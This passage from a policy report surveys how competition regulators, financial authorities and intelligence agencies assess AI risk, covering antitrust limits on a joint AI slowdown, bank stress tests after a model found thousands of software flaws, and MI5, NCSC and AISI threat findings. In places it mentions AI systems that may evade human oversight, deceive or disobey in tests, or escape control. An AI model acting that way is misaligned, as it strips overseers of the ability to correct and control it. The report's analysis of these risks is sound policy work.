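
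In July 2024 the leaders of the CMA, the FTC, the Justice Department's antitrust division and the European Commission's competition arm signed a joint statement. They named the same dangers the CMA had identified and called for fair dealing, products that work with rivals' products, and real choice for customers. They treated control by a few firms as the problem and keeping the market open as the remedy, and regulators have largely kept to this view since.

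Competition regulators' cases have been narrower than their theory that market power is the main risk. In March 2025 Britain's CMA concluded that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. That September an American judge, who had already ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, barred the company from exclusive contracts for its Gemini assistant as well as its search engine. In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating Meta's restrictions on rival AI assistants in WhatsApp.

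A revealing case from 2026 is Nvidia's $12.93 billion deal to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share open AI models. Bologa reports that the Justice Department is examining whether the purchase could lock those developers into Nvidia's chips, which depend on Nvidia's own software. Nvidia has pledged to keep the site open to other companies' hardware. European authorities may struggle to review the deal because EU rules normally require at least two of the merging firms to have an EU turnover above €250 million, and Hugging Face's revenue is only about $150 million worldwide. Nvidia is already contesting in court the EU's review of its purchase of Run:ai, another small company below the threshold, and a ruling is due in December 2026. A turnover test works badly here because Nvidia would gain a site that developers depend on, however small its sales. Separately, the FTC is reportedly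 investigating Arm, which licenses essential processor designs to companies it now competes with in data-centre chips.

### Would more competitors be safer?

Competition regulators mostly deal with safety when an unsafe product would hurt or mislead a customer. In its 2023 report, the CMA discussed false information, fake reviews and fraud, and left wider questions of safety and security to the government and other regulators. This division of labour is sensible, but it meant the CMA did not have to ask whether its own remedy, more competitors, might make a catastrophe more likely.

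Competition between AI developers might make a disaster more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams race to build a powerful AI and each decides how much precaution to take, knowing that precautions slow it down. Adding teams can raise the chance of disaster, especially if cutting corners improves a team's chances of winning more than skill does. The model assumes a single prize for whoever finishes first, whereas AI companies have so far shared a market and can lose customers over an unreliable product, so competition does reward some kinds of care. But subscribers have little reason to pay extra to prevent harms to outsiders, which economists call externalities and do not usually expect competition to fix.

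Competition regulators can reply that concentrated control is itself a danger. If most of an economy runs on one company's model, a single flaw in that model affects everyone, and a government that depends on the company will struggle to discipline it. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports the EU antitrust chief's argument that competition in AI reduces risk. Fortune (2026) reports that even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said he is uneasy about how quickly, and how much by luck, a few AI companies have gained power.

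Both arguments seem right, though nobody has measured how far each one holds. A government could act on both by keeping the market open and setting safety rules for every company in it. The two are harder to reconcile when the companies themselves propose to slow the race.

### When a slowdown is a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harms, an approach known as the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification. A deal between rivals to limit output is a standard example. A joint pause in AI development looks very much like such a deal, as Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026).

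A court may reject a safety defence even if it agrees to hear one. An American engineers' association once banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead accepts that judges might be more lenient with AI companies, since the danger is catastrophic and would mostly harm people outside any transaction. A company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation and triple damages.

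The legal risk depends on how a pause is designed. A laboratory that pauses by itself is fairly safe because it has made no agreement, but its rivals overtake it. Laboratories could instead each sign a contract with the same outside auditor, who would test their models and order a pause when one proved dangerous. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. A formal pact carries the most legal risk but is also the most likely to work, because the commitments, inspections and penalties that would stop the parties from cheating are also evidence that they made an agreement.

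In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The case shows why regulators distrust rivals who discuss how fast to innovate. But it is a poor guide to how they would treat an agreement to slow down a dangerous technology, because the carmakers were withholding something that would have protected the public.

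On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. He asked the American government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day, and OpenAI's Sam Altman added that the companies need not wait for an exemption to begin. Six days later four subscribers to AI services sued all four companies (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They argue that a collective slowdown gives customers less for their money, but do not object to a company slowing down alone or to companies asking Congress for rules. Their complaint relies on the executives' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), and it is doubtful that a few approving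 replies on social media constitute an agreement. But *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs had also said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, reacted within three days. He said that companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption are "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, but Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, called his comments the first public sign of the Trump administration's view. Another senior American official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations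 before judging them, according to Law360. The administration has also dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Ferguson treated the request as evidence about the companies' motives, which is how competition regulators are trained to read a proposal from dominant firms, but he did not say that the danger was imaginary. On barriers to entry, a post defending Anthropic, preserved in The Code/X Archive, points out that the California AI safety law the company supported exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic wants to restrain only the best models and leave those catching up alone. This is a good reply to the charge of shutting out small rivals but a weaker one to the charge of collusion, because leading companies that slowed down together would all save on an expensive race.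 Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that they could sustain a joint slowdown, since Mark Zuckerberg of Meta does not want to join one. A large competitor outside the pact would weaken both its safety benefits and its market power.

Most competition lawyers seem to want something short of an antitrust exemption. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of unnamed experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found little support for an exemption but a good deal for official guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would object to a plan. One expert objected even to weighing safety against competition, saying the agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to do it. If the agencies do lack that authority, a competition regulator who privately fears a catastrophe has no proper way to take that risk into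 account.

### The November 2026 proposals

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safety and security. He also called for laws blocking the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safeguards had improved to match, as Ortutay reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Neither step raises much of a competition problem. Anthropic decided on the delay by itself, and Felstead notes that companies obeying a binding law are plainly not conspiring. Ferguson's suspicion of companies that ask for regulation would still apply, though he voiced it eleven weeks before Amodei called for these laws.

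OpenAI's proposal of the same day is harder to fit within competition law. Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Someone worried about losing control of AI would see this as a way to slow its development, but a competition regulator may see an agreement among rivals to limit the quality of their products. Most of the difficulty would disappear if a government imposed the limits. If officials only encouraged them, the companies could still be liable, since official approval does not generally excuse a cartel under American or European law. That matters for the European Commission, whose president, Ursula von der Leyen, has promised to bring laboratories together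 to discuss how authorities can help them slow down, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*.

### Why security agencies may prefer a few large companies

An intelligence agency that wants to know what the most dangerous models can do would rather deal with five companies than fifty. It can vet their key staff, share secret warnings with them and test their models before release. Large companies can also better afford to protect a model from foreign spies. If hundreds of firms held equally powerful models, the agency would have to worry about the worst-defended firm. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can take it back. A defence ministry that wants to stay ahead of a rival state has a further reason to treat its national champions leniently.

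American officials have had this argument before. In 1981 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, urged the Justice Department to drop its case against the telephone monopoly AT&T, because the armed forces relied on its single national network. The department continued the case, and AT&T agreed to a break-up the next year. In the 1990s the Pentagon encouraged arms manufacturers to merge. By 2022 it was complaining that the number of major aerospace and defence contractors had fallen from 51 to five, which left it with less choice and more exposure to any one supplier's problems. Security agencies that favour large companies may therefore change their view after years of buying from them.

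Sharing warnings about threats is easier to reconcile with competition than agreeing on how fast to develop AI. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would create a narrow antitrust exemption for laboratories that exchange information about threats. Congress gave similar protection in 2015 to companies that tell one another about cyber attacks. Under the bill, two laboratories could share information about a hacker who was misusing both their models, but they would get no protection for agreeing to postpone their next models.

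## Financial authorities: AI as a threat to the financial system

Financial authorities, which include central banks, bank supervisors and parts of treasuries, have more practice than other economic officials in planning for disasters that may never happen. Competition regulators object to dependence on a few technology companies mainly because it raises prices and narrows choice. Financial authorities also worry that those companies' customers could all stop operating on the same day.

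Much of that practice dates from the 2008 crisis, after which governments created bodies to watch for the next one. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) brings the country's financial regulators together under the Treasury Secretary. In Britain, the primary task of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) is to find and reduce systemic risks. It supports the government's aims for growth and employment only "subject to that", according to the Bank's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Few other economic agencies have a mandate that ranks any kind of safety above growth.

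### Stress tests and shared suppliers

Systemic risk exists because banks owe each other money, hold similar assets and run on similar technology. A bank that fails cannot repay the others, and its failure may frighten depositors into withdrawing their money from healthy banks. Choices that are sensible for each bank can also add to the risk. For example, a bank has good reason to rent computing from the most reliable cloud company, but if every bank does so, a fault at that company stops them all.

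The authorities' main tool is the stress test. Officials write a scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices. Each bank works out what it would lose, and the officials check whether its capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, would stay above a minimum. A bank that falls short may have to raise more capital or pay out less to shareholders. Nobody has to estimate how likely the scenario is or show that the precaution is worth its cost. British regulators ask only that the scenario be "severe but plausible". They avoid a calculation that they could not do well, but the test relies heavily on the judgment of whoever decides what is plausible.

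### Two messages from the US Treasury

On 23 March 2026 the US Treasury announced four roundtables on AI for banks, technology firms and regulators, run jointly with FSOC's office. In the press release, *Treasury Launches the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Innovation Series*, Secretary Scott Bessent welcomed a move from constraint towards an approach that "recognizes failure to adopt productivity-enhancing technology as its own risk". Christina Skinner, the Treasury official responsible for FSOC, gave a safety reason for this approach, saying that the financial system becomes less secure when banks cannot use better tools against fraud.

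Two weeks later, on 7 April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest banks to the Treasury at short notice to discuss Mythos. Anthropic, which developed the new AI model, said it could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), the group included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Regulators class all the banks involved as systemically important. The Trump administration was in court with Anthropic at the time over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, but some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the meeting was about systemic risk rather than that dispute.

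On the same day, the Treasury held its second roundtable, on "value generation and efficiency". Participants discussed how AI could support financial stability by raising productivity, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

The two messages are compatible, since a bank with a good model can look for its own flaws before an attacker does. The Treasury also stood by its March message. When the roundtables ended in May, Skinner said that old regulations can make banks reluctant to innovate and that this reluctance "can become a source of financial stability risk" (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series*, 2026). But the March argument treats regulation as the main obstacle to a safer system, whereas the danger in April came from a private company's product over which financial regulators had little influence.

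Bessent's position seems to have shifted further than his department's press releases show. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026), published by Semafor on 26 June, reported that Bessent had spent the months since the meeting steering the administration away from a hands-off approach and had helped to shape an executive order on reviewing advanced models. That week he called the balance between innovation and safety "a very difficult calculus" and said the purpose of getting it right was to keep America's lead over China.

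### From a software flaw to a payments failure

Banks' software has always had flaws, but finding them used to take skilled people a long time. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, the freely shared code that many companies build on, and had reported 1,596 of them to its maintainers. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. The Bank of England, which collected these figures in July, expected such volumes to continue.

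Repairing a software flaw takes longer than finding one. A bank has to confirm that the flaw is real, work out which of its systems contain it, obtain a fix, test it and install it without interrupting service. An attacker needs only one flaw that the bank has missed. Hurried repairs can also bring systems down, so a surge in newly found flaws could cause outages even if no criminal ever used them, as Andrew Bailey (2026), governor of the Bank of England, told MPs in July. Because banks share software and suppliers, the same flaw may expose many of them at once.

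An outage would do the most damage in the systems banks use to pay each other. Mueller, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that Bessent took up AI policy partly because of banks' warnings about the Federal Reserve's payment systems. One of these systems, Fedwire, carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. The few private alternatives could not take over all of that traffic.

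Banks count on money that arrives during the day to cover the payments they make. If Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system, stopped, a bank owed billions could not collect the money and might then be unable to pay others. Something similar happened on a small scale in 1985, when a software fault stopped the Bank of New York from delivering government bonds to buyers. The bank had to keep paying for incoming bonds without being paid for the ones it couldn't deliver. It borrowed more than $20 billion overnight from the Federal Reserve, which could lend the money only because its own systems were working.

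The public evidence for an attack of this kind was indirect in April. None of the examples Anthropic had published involved a financial institution, though in one test Mythos broke into a browser in a way that would have let a hostile website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. AISI, the British model-testing institute, later found that the newest models could complete simulated attacks on small company networks, but those networks had no defenders. The Bank concluded in July that there was not yet evidence that models could reliably beat well-defended targets, and that firms should not assume this would last. It also cited evidence that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. On that estimate, freely available models would match what Mythos could do in April between August and December 2026.

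The FPC set out three scenarios. In the best, defenders keep up, but face constant strain and a new dependence on a handful of AI companies. In the second, the big banks protect themselves, but trouble at a small shared supplier or a telecoms company disrupts several of them together. In the worst, the backlog of unrepaired flaws grows sharply and attackers exploit it at many firms at once, which disrupts payments and trading and damages confidence in the whole system. As is usual in stress testing, the committee did not say how likely each scenario was.

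The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reached a similar view. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) describe the risks to financial stability as "material, nonlinear, and rapidly escalating". They are more concerned about familiar attacks coming faster and in greater numbers, through technology that many institutions share, than about new kinds of attack.

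### The Bank of England and the British Treasury

The Bank of England had written to ministers about AI on 1 April, six days before the meeting in Washington. The ministers had asked in January how it would enable "safe AI innovation", and wanted yearly reports on how its approach had helped growth. *The Bank and the PRA’s response to HMT, DSIT and DBT* (Breeden and Woods, 2026) therefore began with the opportunities. The two deputy governors reported that most of the firms they had consulted saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules, though these firms would have to follow them. They left open "whether further action or guardrails might be needed".

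Breeden and Woods also listed four risks that a group of outside experts was studying for the Bank: dependence on a few AI suppliers, the growing use of AI in lending and trading, systems whose decisions nobody can explain, and problems that AI could spread quickly between markets. Cyber attack was not among them, although the FPC had included it in its own list of AI risks a year earlier. By July, cyber attack took up most of a chapter in the *Financial Stability Report*.

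Sarah Breeden's second letter of 1 April was to a committee of MPs that had accused the Bank of waiting to see what AI would do. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the charge. She told the MPs about scenario work on AI that would feed into the Bank's stress tests, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*. On the same day, she presented the Bank to ministers as supporting AI adoption and to MPs as planning for bad outcomes. Both were fair answers to the questions she had been asked.

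At the end of June she said, "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. She doubted that a person could approve everything these agents do. teiss' *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI* describes this as her first signal that AI might need its own rules.

Two weeks later, on 14 July, the British Treasury published the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), which describes wider use of AI as a "strategic imperative" for growth and competitiveness. Two bank executives, Harriet Rees of Starling Bank and Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds Banking Group, wrote the plan as independent "AI Champions" appointed by the government. Keir Starmer's government accepted the recommendations addressed to it.

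Rees and Dhawan mostly want to keep the existing rules. A summary by the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports strong support among firms for the present technology-neutral approach over new regimes for AI, along with a request for a single authoritative source of guidance. Under the plan, firms would voluntarily share reports of AI incidents and near misses. Rees and Dhawan are more open to new rules for chatbots that give financial advice. About 26 per cent of British adults use general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, according to Financial Institutions News (2026), usually without realising that the tools are unregulated and that users have no recourse if the advice is wrong.

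Rees and Dhawan accept that British banks currently have no choice but to rely on a small number of technology providers. They propose speeding up the critical third-party regime, under which the Treasury can designate a company outside finance, giving financial regulators oversight of the services it sells to banks. *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, gives 13 July as the date of designation for four cloud and technology providers. This is real regulation of technology companies, and it follows directly from fear of a common failure. But it concerns the reliability of what they sell to banks, so it would do little about a model that criminals had obtained elsewhere.

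International bodies have so far favoured guidance and better information. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the large economies and which Bailey chairs, consulted in June on twelve "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) wants central banks to find out which AI systems their banks depend on and whether AI-driven traders would all buy or sell together. Bailey told the G20 in August that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). Access to the strongest models for defence was still restricted, which gave countries without an AI industry a particular reason to want cooperation.

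### AI investment and share prices

Financial authorities also worry that investors have paid too much for AI. The S&P 500 index of large American companies makes up about half the value of the world's stock markets, and the Bank of England estimates that AI companies make up about half of the S&P 500, twice their share in 2022. Roughly a quarter of the world's share value therefore depends on a single technology. Investors who pay current prices are assuming that companies will build the planned data centres, that lenders will keep financing them and that customers will pay for the results.

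The companies also depend on one another, so a disappointment at one could hurt the others. In the cloud partnerships that competition regulators have studied, for example, the AI developer spends some of the investor's money on the investor's own cloud services. Borrowing adds to the danger. The five largest AI-focused technology companies accounted for 3 per cent of outstanding high-quality corporate debt in US dollars at the end of 2025, but for over 15 per cent of new issuance in the first months of 2026. Much of the debt behind data centres runs for more than ten years, and the buildings may be out of date before the owners have repaid it.

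Bank staff tested a scenario in which American shares fell by 45 per cent over six quarters and companies' borrowing costs rose steeply. British output fell by 2.2 percentage points in this scenario, about half of it because of more expensive credit and a little over a third because of lower share prices. British banks had already passed tests at least as harsh, so the Bank thought a fall in shares alone would be unlikely to threaten the system. It was less sure what would happen if government debt also came under pressure, since investors expect growth from AI to help governments carry their debts.

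By November, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) was more worried. In that month's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), it called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to another.

The two worries are in tension, because shares would fall if AI disappointed, while the cyber threat grows as AI improves. An official who thought only about market stability would have a reason to oppose a legal limit on training new models, or the joint slowdown that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed, because either might reduce the earnings that investors expect.

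### Disasters that do not start in a bank

The FPC would assess an engineered pandemic as a fall in output, a wave of unpaid loans and a rush for cash. It could ask whether banks had enough capital to withstand these, as regulators did in 2020, and might well find that they did. Deaths would matter only through their effect on the economy. This is a reasonable division of labour for a committee that exists to protect the financial system, but it means that banks can pass a stress test even when the scenario is a catastrophe for the public.

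Concern about loss of control has come closest to going beyond this limit. In November the FPC wrote that recent incidents had shown "the challenges in aligning and controlling both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics". Few economic agencies have described the problem so plainly. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee discussed it as a source of cyber and operational risk, and also examined agents that behave as intended but react to the same information in the same way, which could make markets more volatile.

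The remedies are limited in the same way. The Bank is considering whether banks should be able to rebuild their systems from scratch in an isolated environment, and whether the industry needs a backup facility that could provide a minimum service during an outage. Both would help after an attack on payments, but they assume that the disruption ends and that people are still able to repair the damage. Neither affects which models a developer trains or releases. The only measure in April that did was the decision to withhold Mythos from the public, and Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, told Fox News that this depended on Anthropic's agreement.

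The requirement that a scenario be "severe but plausible" also limits how severe it can be. Supervisors use stress tests to decide how much capital a bank needs, and no amount would help if most of its customers were dead or AI systems had permanently escaped human control. Such a scenario would be useless in a stress test, however likely it was. Bailey told MPs that for threats that begin outside finance, the Bank relies on the National Cyber Security Centre for intelligence and on AISI for AI expertise.

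## Intelligence and cyber agencies: hostile use and loss of control

The agencies that the Bank of England relies on to assess threats from outside finance focus on how attackers might use AI. Unlike bank supervisors, who want to know whether the financial system would withstand a given shock, intelligence analysts try to work out who might cause it and whether they are getting better at it.

The agencies' case begins with the fact that hostile states and criminals use whatever AI is available, without waiting for an impact assessment. A law that keeps a model off the British market does not stop a hacker abroad who has downloaded a similar one. A guest commentary for RUSI applied this reasoning to Mythos. OpenAI had already introduced a model for cyber security work, and a Chinese company, 360 Digital Security Group, had reported progress with its own. Governments therefore could not contain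 this class of capability, which was "likely to diffuse", by restricting one model.

Warnings also have to come well before the harm, because defences take a long time to build and officials may not have proof that an attack is likely until it happens. A water company may need years to replace its old control systems, and nobody can build a vaccine factory in the week after an outbreak.

This reasoning is most persuasive for dangers from which a country could not recover. If a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance over ten years is nearly 10 per cent, yet in any one of those years the government will probably have seen nothing go wrong. To prepare at all, it has to act on weaker evidence, such as laboratory tests and near misses. But similar reasoning would justify attention to almost any disaster that someone can describe, so analysts need a way to decide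 which dangers deserve a minister's time.

### How analysts build a threat assessment

Analysts usually break a threat down into capability, intent and opportunity. For a criminal gang that might attack a hospital's computers, capability means the gang's skills, money and tools. Intent is whether it wants to attack hospitals, which analysts infer from its past conduct, public statements, informants and intercepted messages. Opportunity is whether the hospital is exposed, perhaps because it runs software with an unfixed flaw. A gang that lacks any one of these is not much of a threat.

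AI mostly affects hostile actors' capability, but also their opportunity when a model finds the flaw they exploit. The NCSC's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), judges that AI is unlikely to change what these actors want but "highly likely" to make them faster and more efficient.

Officials gave phrases like "highly likely" fixed meanings because they had found that they understood such phrases differently. In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the office responsible, meant a chance of about 65 per cent. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. British analysts now use a common yardstick for these phrases, and the NCSC applies it to every judgement and prediction it makes.

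| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% or more |

The gaps between the ranges discourage arguments over differences that no analyst could detect. But the scale is awkward for catastrophic risk, because "remote chance" covers everything from a one-in-twenty chance of mass death, which would be a national emergency, to a one-in-a-billion chance, which a minister could safely ignore.

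Analysts state their confidence in a judgement separately from its likelihood. They rate confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on how good the sources are and how much rests on assumption. Someone can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, but low confidence in an estimate that a dictator has a 50 per cent chance of falling this year. Because readers easily confuse the two, American rules forbid analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

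Loss of control fits this method poorly because there may be no intent to assess. Nuclear safety engineers instead estimate how often things fail. An equivalent for AI would cover what a system can do, how often it deceives or disobeys people in tests, and how much access its operators have given it. AISI's work comes close to this, but the science is young, and nobody has a record of past losses of control from which to calculate a rate.

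Threat assessments normally leave out the cost of remedies, including any lost growth, because by convention intelligence analysts describe the danger and leave policy to ministers. Analysts who favoured a policy might otherwise distort the threat to support it. Some agencies do estimate the financial cost of the harm. The head of Australia's domestic security service, ASIO, announced in 2025 that espionage had cost the country A$12.5 billion in a year. But a treasury would also need to know how much of that loss a given measure would prevent.

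### McCallum's speeches of 2025 and 2026

In his speech of 16 October 2025, McCallum discussed AI after terrorism, Russia, Iran and China. He began with its misuse, including by hostile states that use it to manipulate elections and improve their cyber attacks. He then described how MI5 uses AI to find the one image with a gun in it in a large collection, or a phrase in suspects' messages that reveals an assassination plot. After that, he turned to "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control".

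He presented these systems as a potential future risk that MI5 needed to "scope out", but he also cautioned against hype and said that AI "may never 'mean' us harm". He gave no estimate of how likely the risk was, in numbers or in words. His call to think about it now would be justified at almost any probability above zero, which makes it hard to dispute or test.

McCallum was blunter in his next annual speech, on 13 October 2026. Constantin's *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (2026) quotes him as saying that people had "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are". In 2025 he had spoken of would-be terrorists trying to use AI, and he now said MI5 had caught terrorists who wanted it for reconnaissance and better methods of attack. He worried most that AI could help with biological weapons, which he said had not happened yet. CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI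 supercharges rising threats* (2026) adds that he feared fairly unsophisticated groups would become more capable if governments failed to put effective "guardrails" around the technology. He had left remedies to others a year earlier, so this was a small step towards policy, though "guardrails" can mean anything from voluntary testing to a ban.

He also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, with experts from AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency. It is MI5's third such centre, after those for terrorism and state threats, and its job is to "separate the bluster from the realities". McCallum said it would give the government "a single version of the truth" where departments might otherwise offer competing views.

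A common assessment is useful because a minister who hears three different estimates of the same danger from three departments may well ignore them all. But competing views have also been valuable. When American intelligence agencies wrote in 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, the State Department's small intelligence bureau correctly dissented in the same document. None of the new centre's named partners is an economic agency, so a treasury that doubts one of the centre's judgements will probably have to object from outside.

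### Threats the agencies already see

The agencies have more evidence for cyber attacks than for any other threat. In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. In a later assessment, which looked ahead to 2027, it judged it highly likely that AI tools would help a wider range of state and non-state attackers break into systems. It also warned that building AI into critical infrastructure almost certainly gives attackers more targets.

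By 3 November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents within months. He pointed to the number of flaws that technology companies were finding and repairing. The maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

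Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers used hacking software originally written to test defences, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited only known weaknesses, which is consistent with Horne's view that the underlying fault is neglect. Constantin (2026) quotes him in *NCSC annual review* as saying, "For decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap."

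Agencies in other countries broadly agree. The Australian Signals Directorate, GCHQ's counterpart, concluded in its cyber threat report for 2024–25 that AI almost certainly lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in a joint alert that AI would transform both attack and defence within months, not years.

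Evidence of AI in propaganda and espionage is patchier. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* notes that the American Department of Homeland Security has highlighted news bulletins that Islamic State supporters broadcast with an AI-generated presenter in combat fatigues. The American intelligence community's annual threat assessment for 2025 judged that China's army probably planned to use language models to create fake news and imitate people online. It treated AI largely as a contest with China, and said China aimed to replace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to do most of the work in trying to break into about thirty organisations, though only a few of the attempts succeeded.

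### Threats they expect

The agencies' warnings about biological weapons are forecasts, and specialists disagree about who would benefit from AI. McCallum worries about people with little skill. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London thinks well-resourced groups and states are the more immediate concern, because AI "amplifies expertise that is already there". An amateur with good instructions would still have to obtain the materials, master the laboratory technique and find a way to spread the agent. If Lentzos is right, the usual methods of watching hostile states and organised groups remain useful, whereas McCallum's concern would require MI5 to find lone individuals who may never have come to its attention.

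Loss of control has quickly gone from a closing remark in a speech to a subject of government planning. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (12 October 2026) listed it among the risks to essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The NCSC and AISI are working out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are used to. On 13 October, OpenAI told MPs that more incidents involving rogue AI might come to light.

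Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, went further in a speech in Doha on 5 December. ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) reports that she described "potentially catastrophic risks" from people who might use AI to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons. She also called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "imminent", and wanted mechanisms to keep such systems from outgrowing human control. "Imminent" is not on the yardstick, so her audience could not tell how probable she thought this was. Metreweli also proposed that developers open their laboratories to testing and keep people involved in all key decisions, and that Britain use its G20 presidency to seek a global agreement. The convention that spies describe threats and leave policy to others seems to be weakening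 on AI.

### What AISI's tests have found

The best public evidence behind these warnings comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, which brought together two years of tests on more than 30 models. On cyber security tasks suited to an apprentice, the models' average success rate rose from just over 10 per cent in early 2024 to 50 per cent in late 2025. In 2025, for the first time, a model completed a task that would normally need someone with more than ten years' experience. AISI also found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months.

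In AISI's biology and chemistry tests, the best models by the end of 2025 did up to 90 per cent better than people with doctorates at working out why a laboratory experiment had failed. In another study, novices with access to a model were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for producing a virus as novices who had only the internet.

Someone with a workable plan would still have to do difficult laboratory work to make a virus. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices harmless tasks of the kind needed to make a virus, in a real laboratory. About 5 per cent of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. The models seemed to help a little with some individual steps. Lentzos's view of amateurs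 looks closer to the truth than McCallum's for the models of mid-2025, but models have improved a good deal since.

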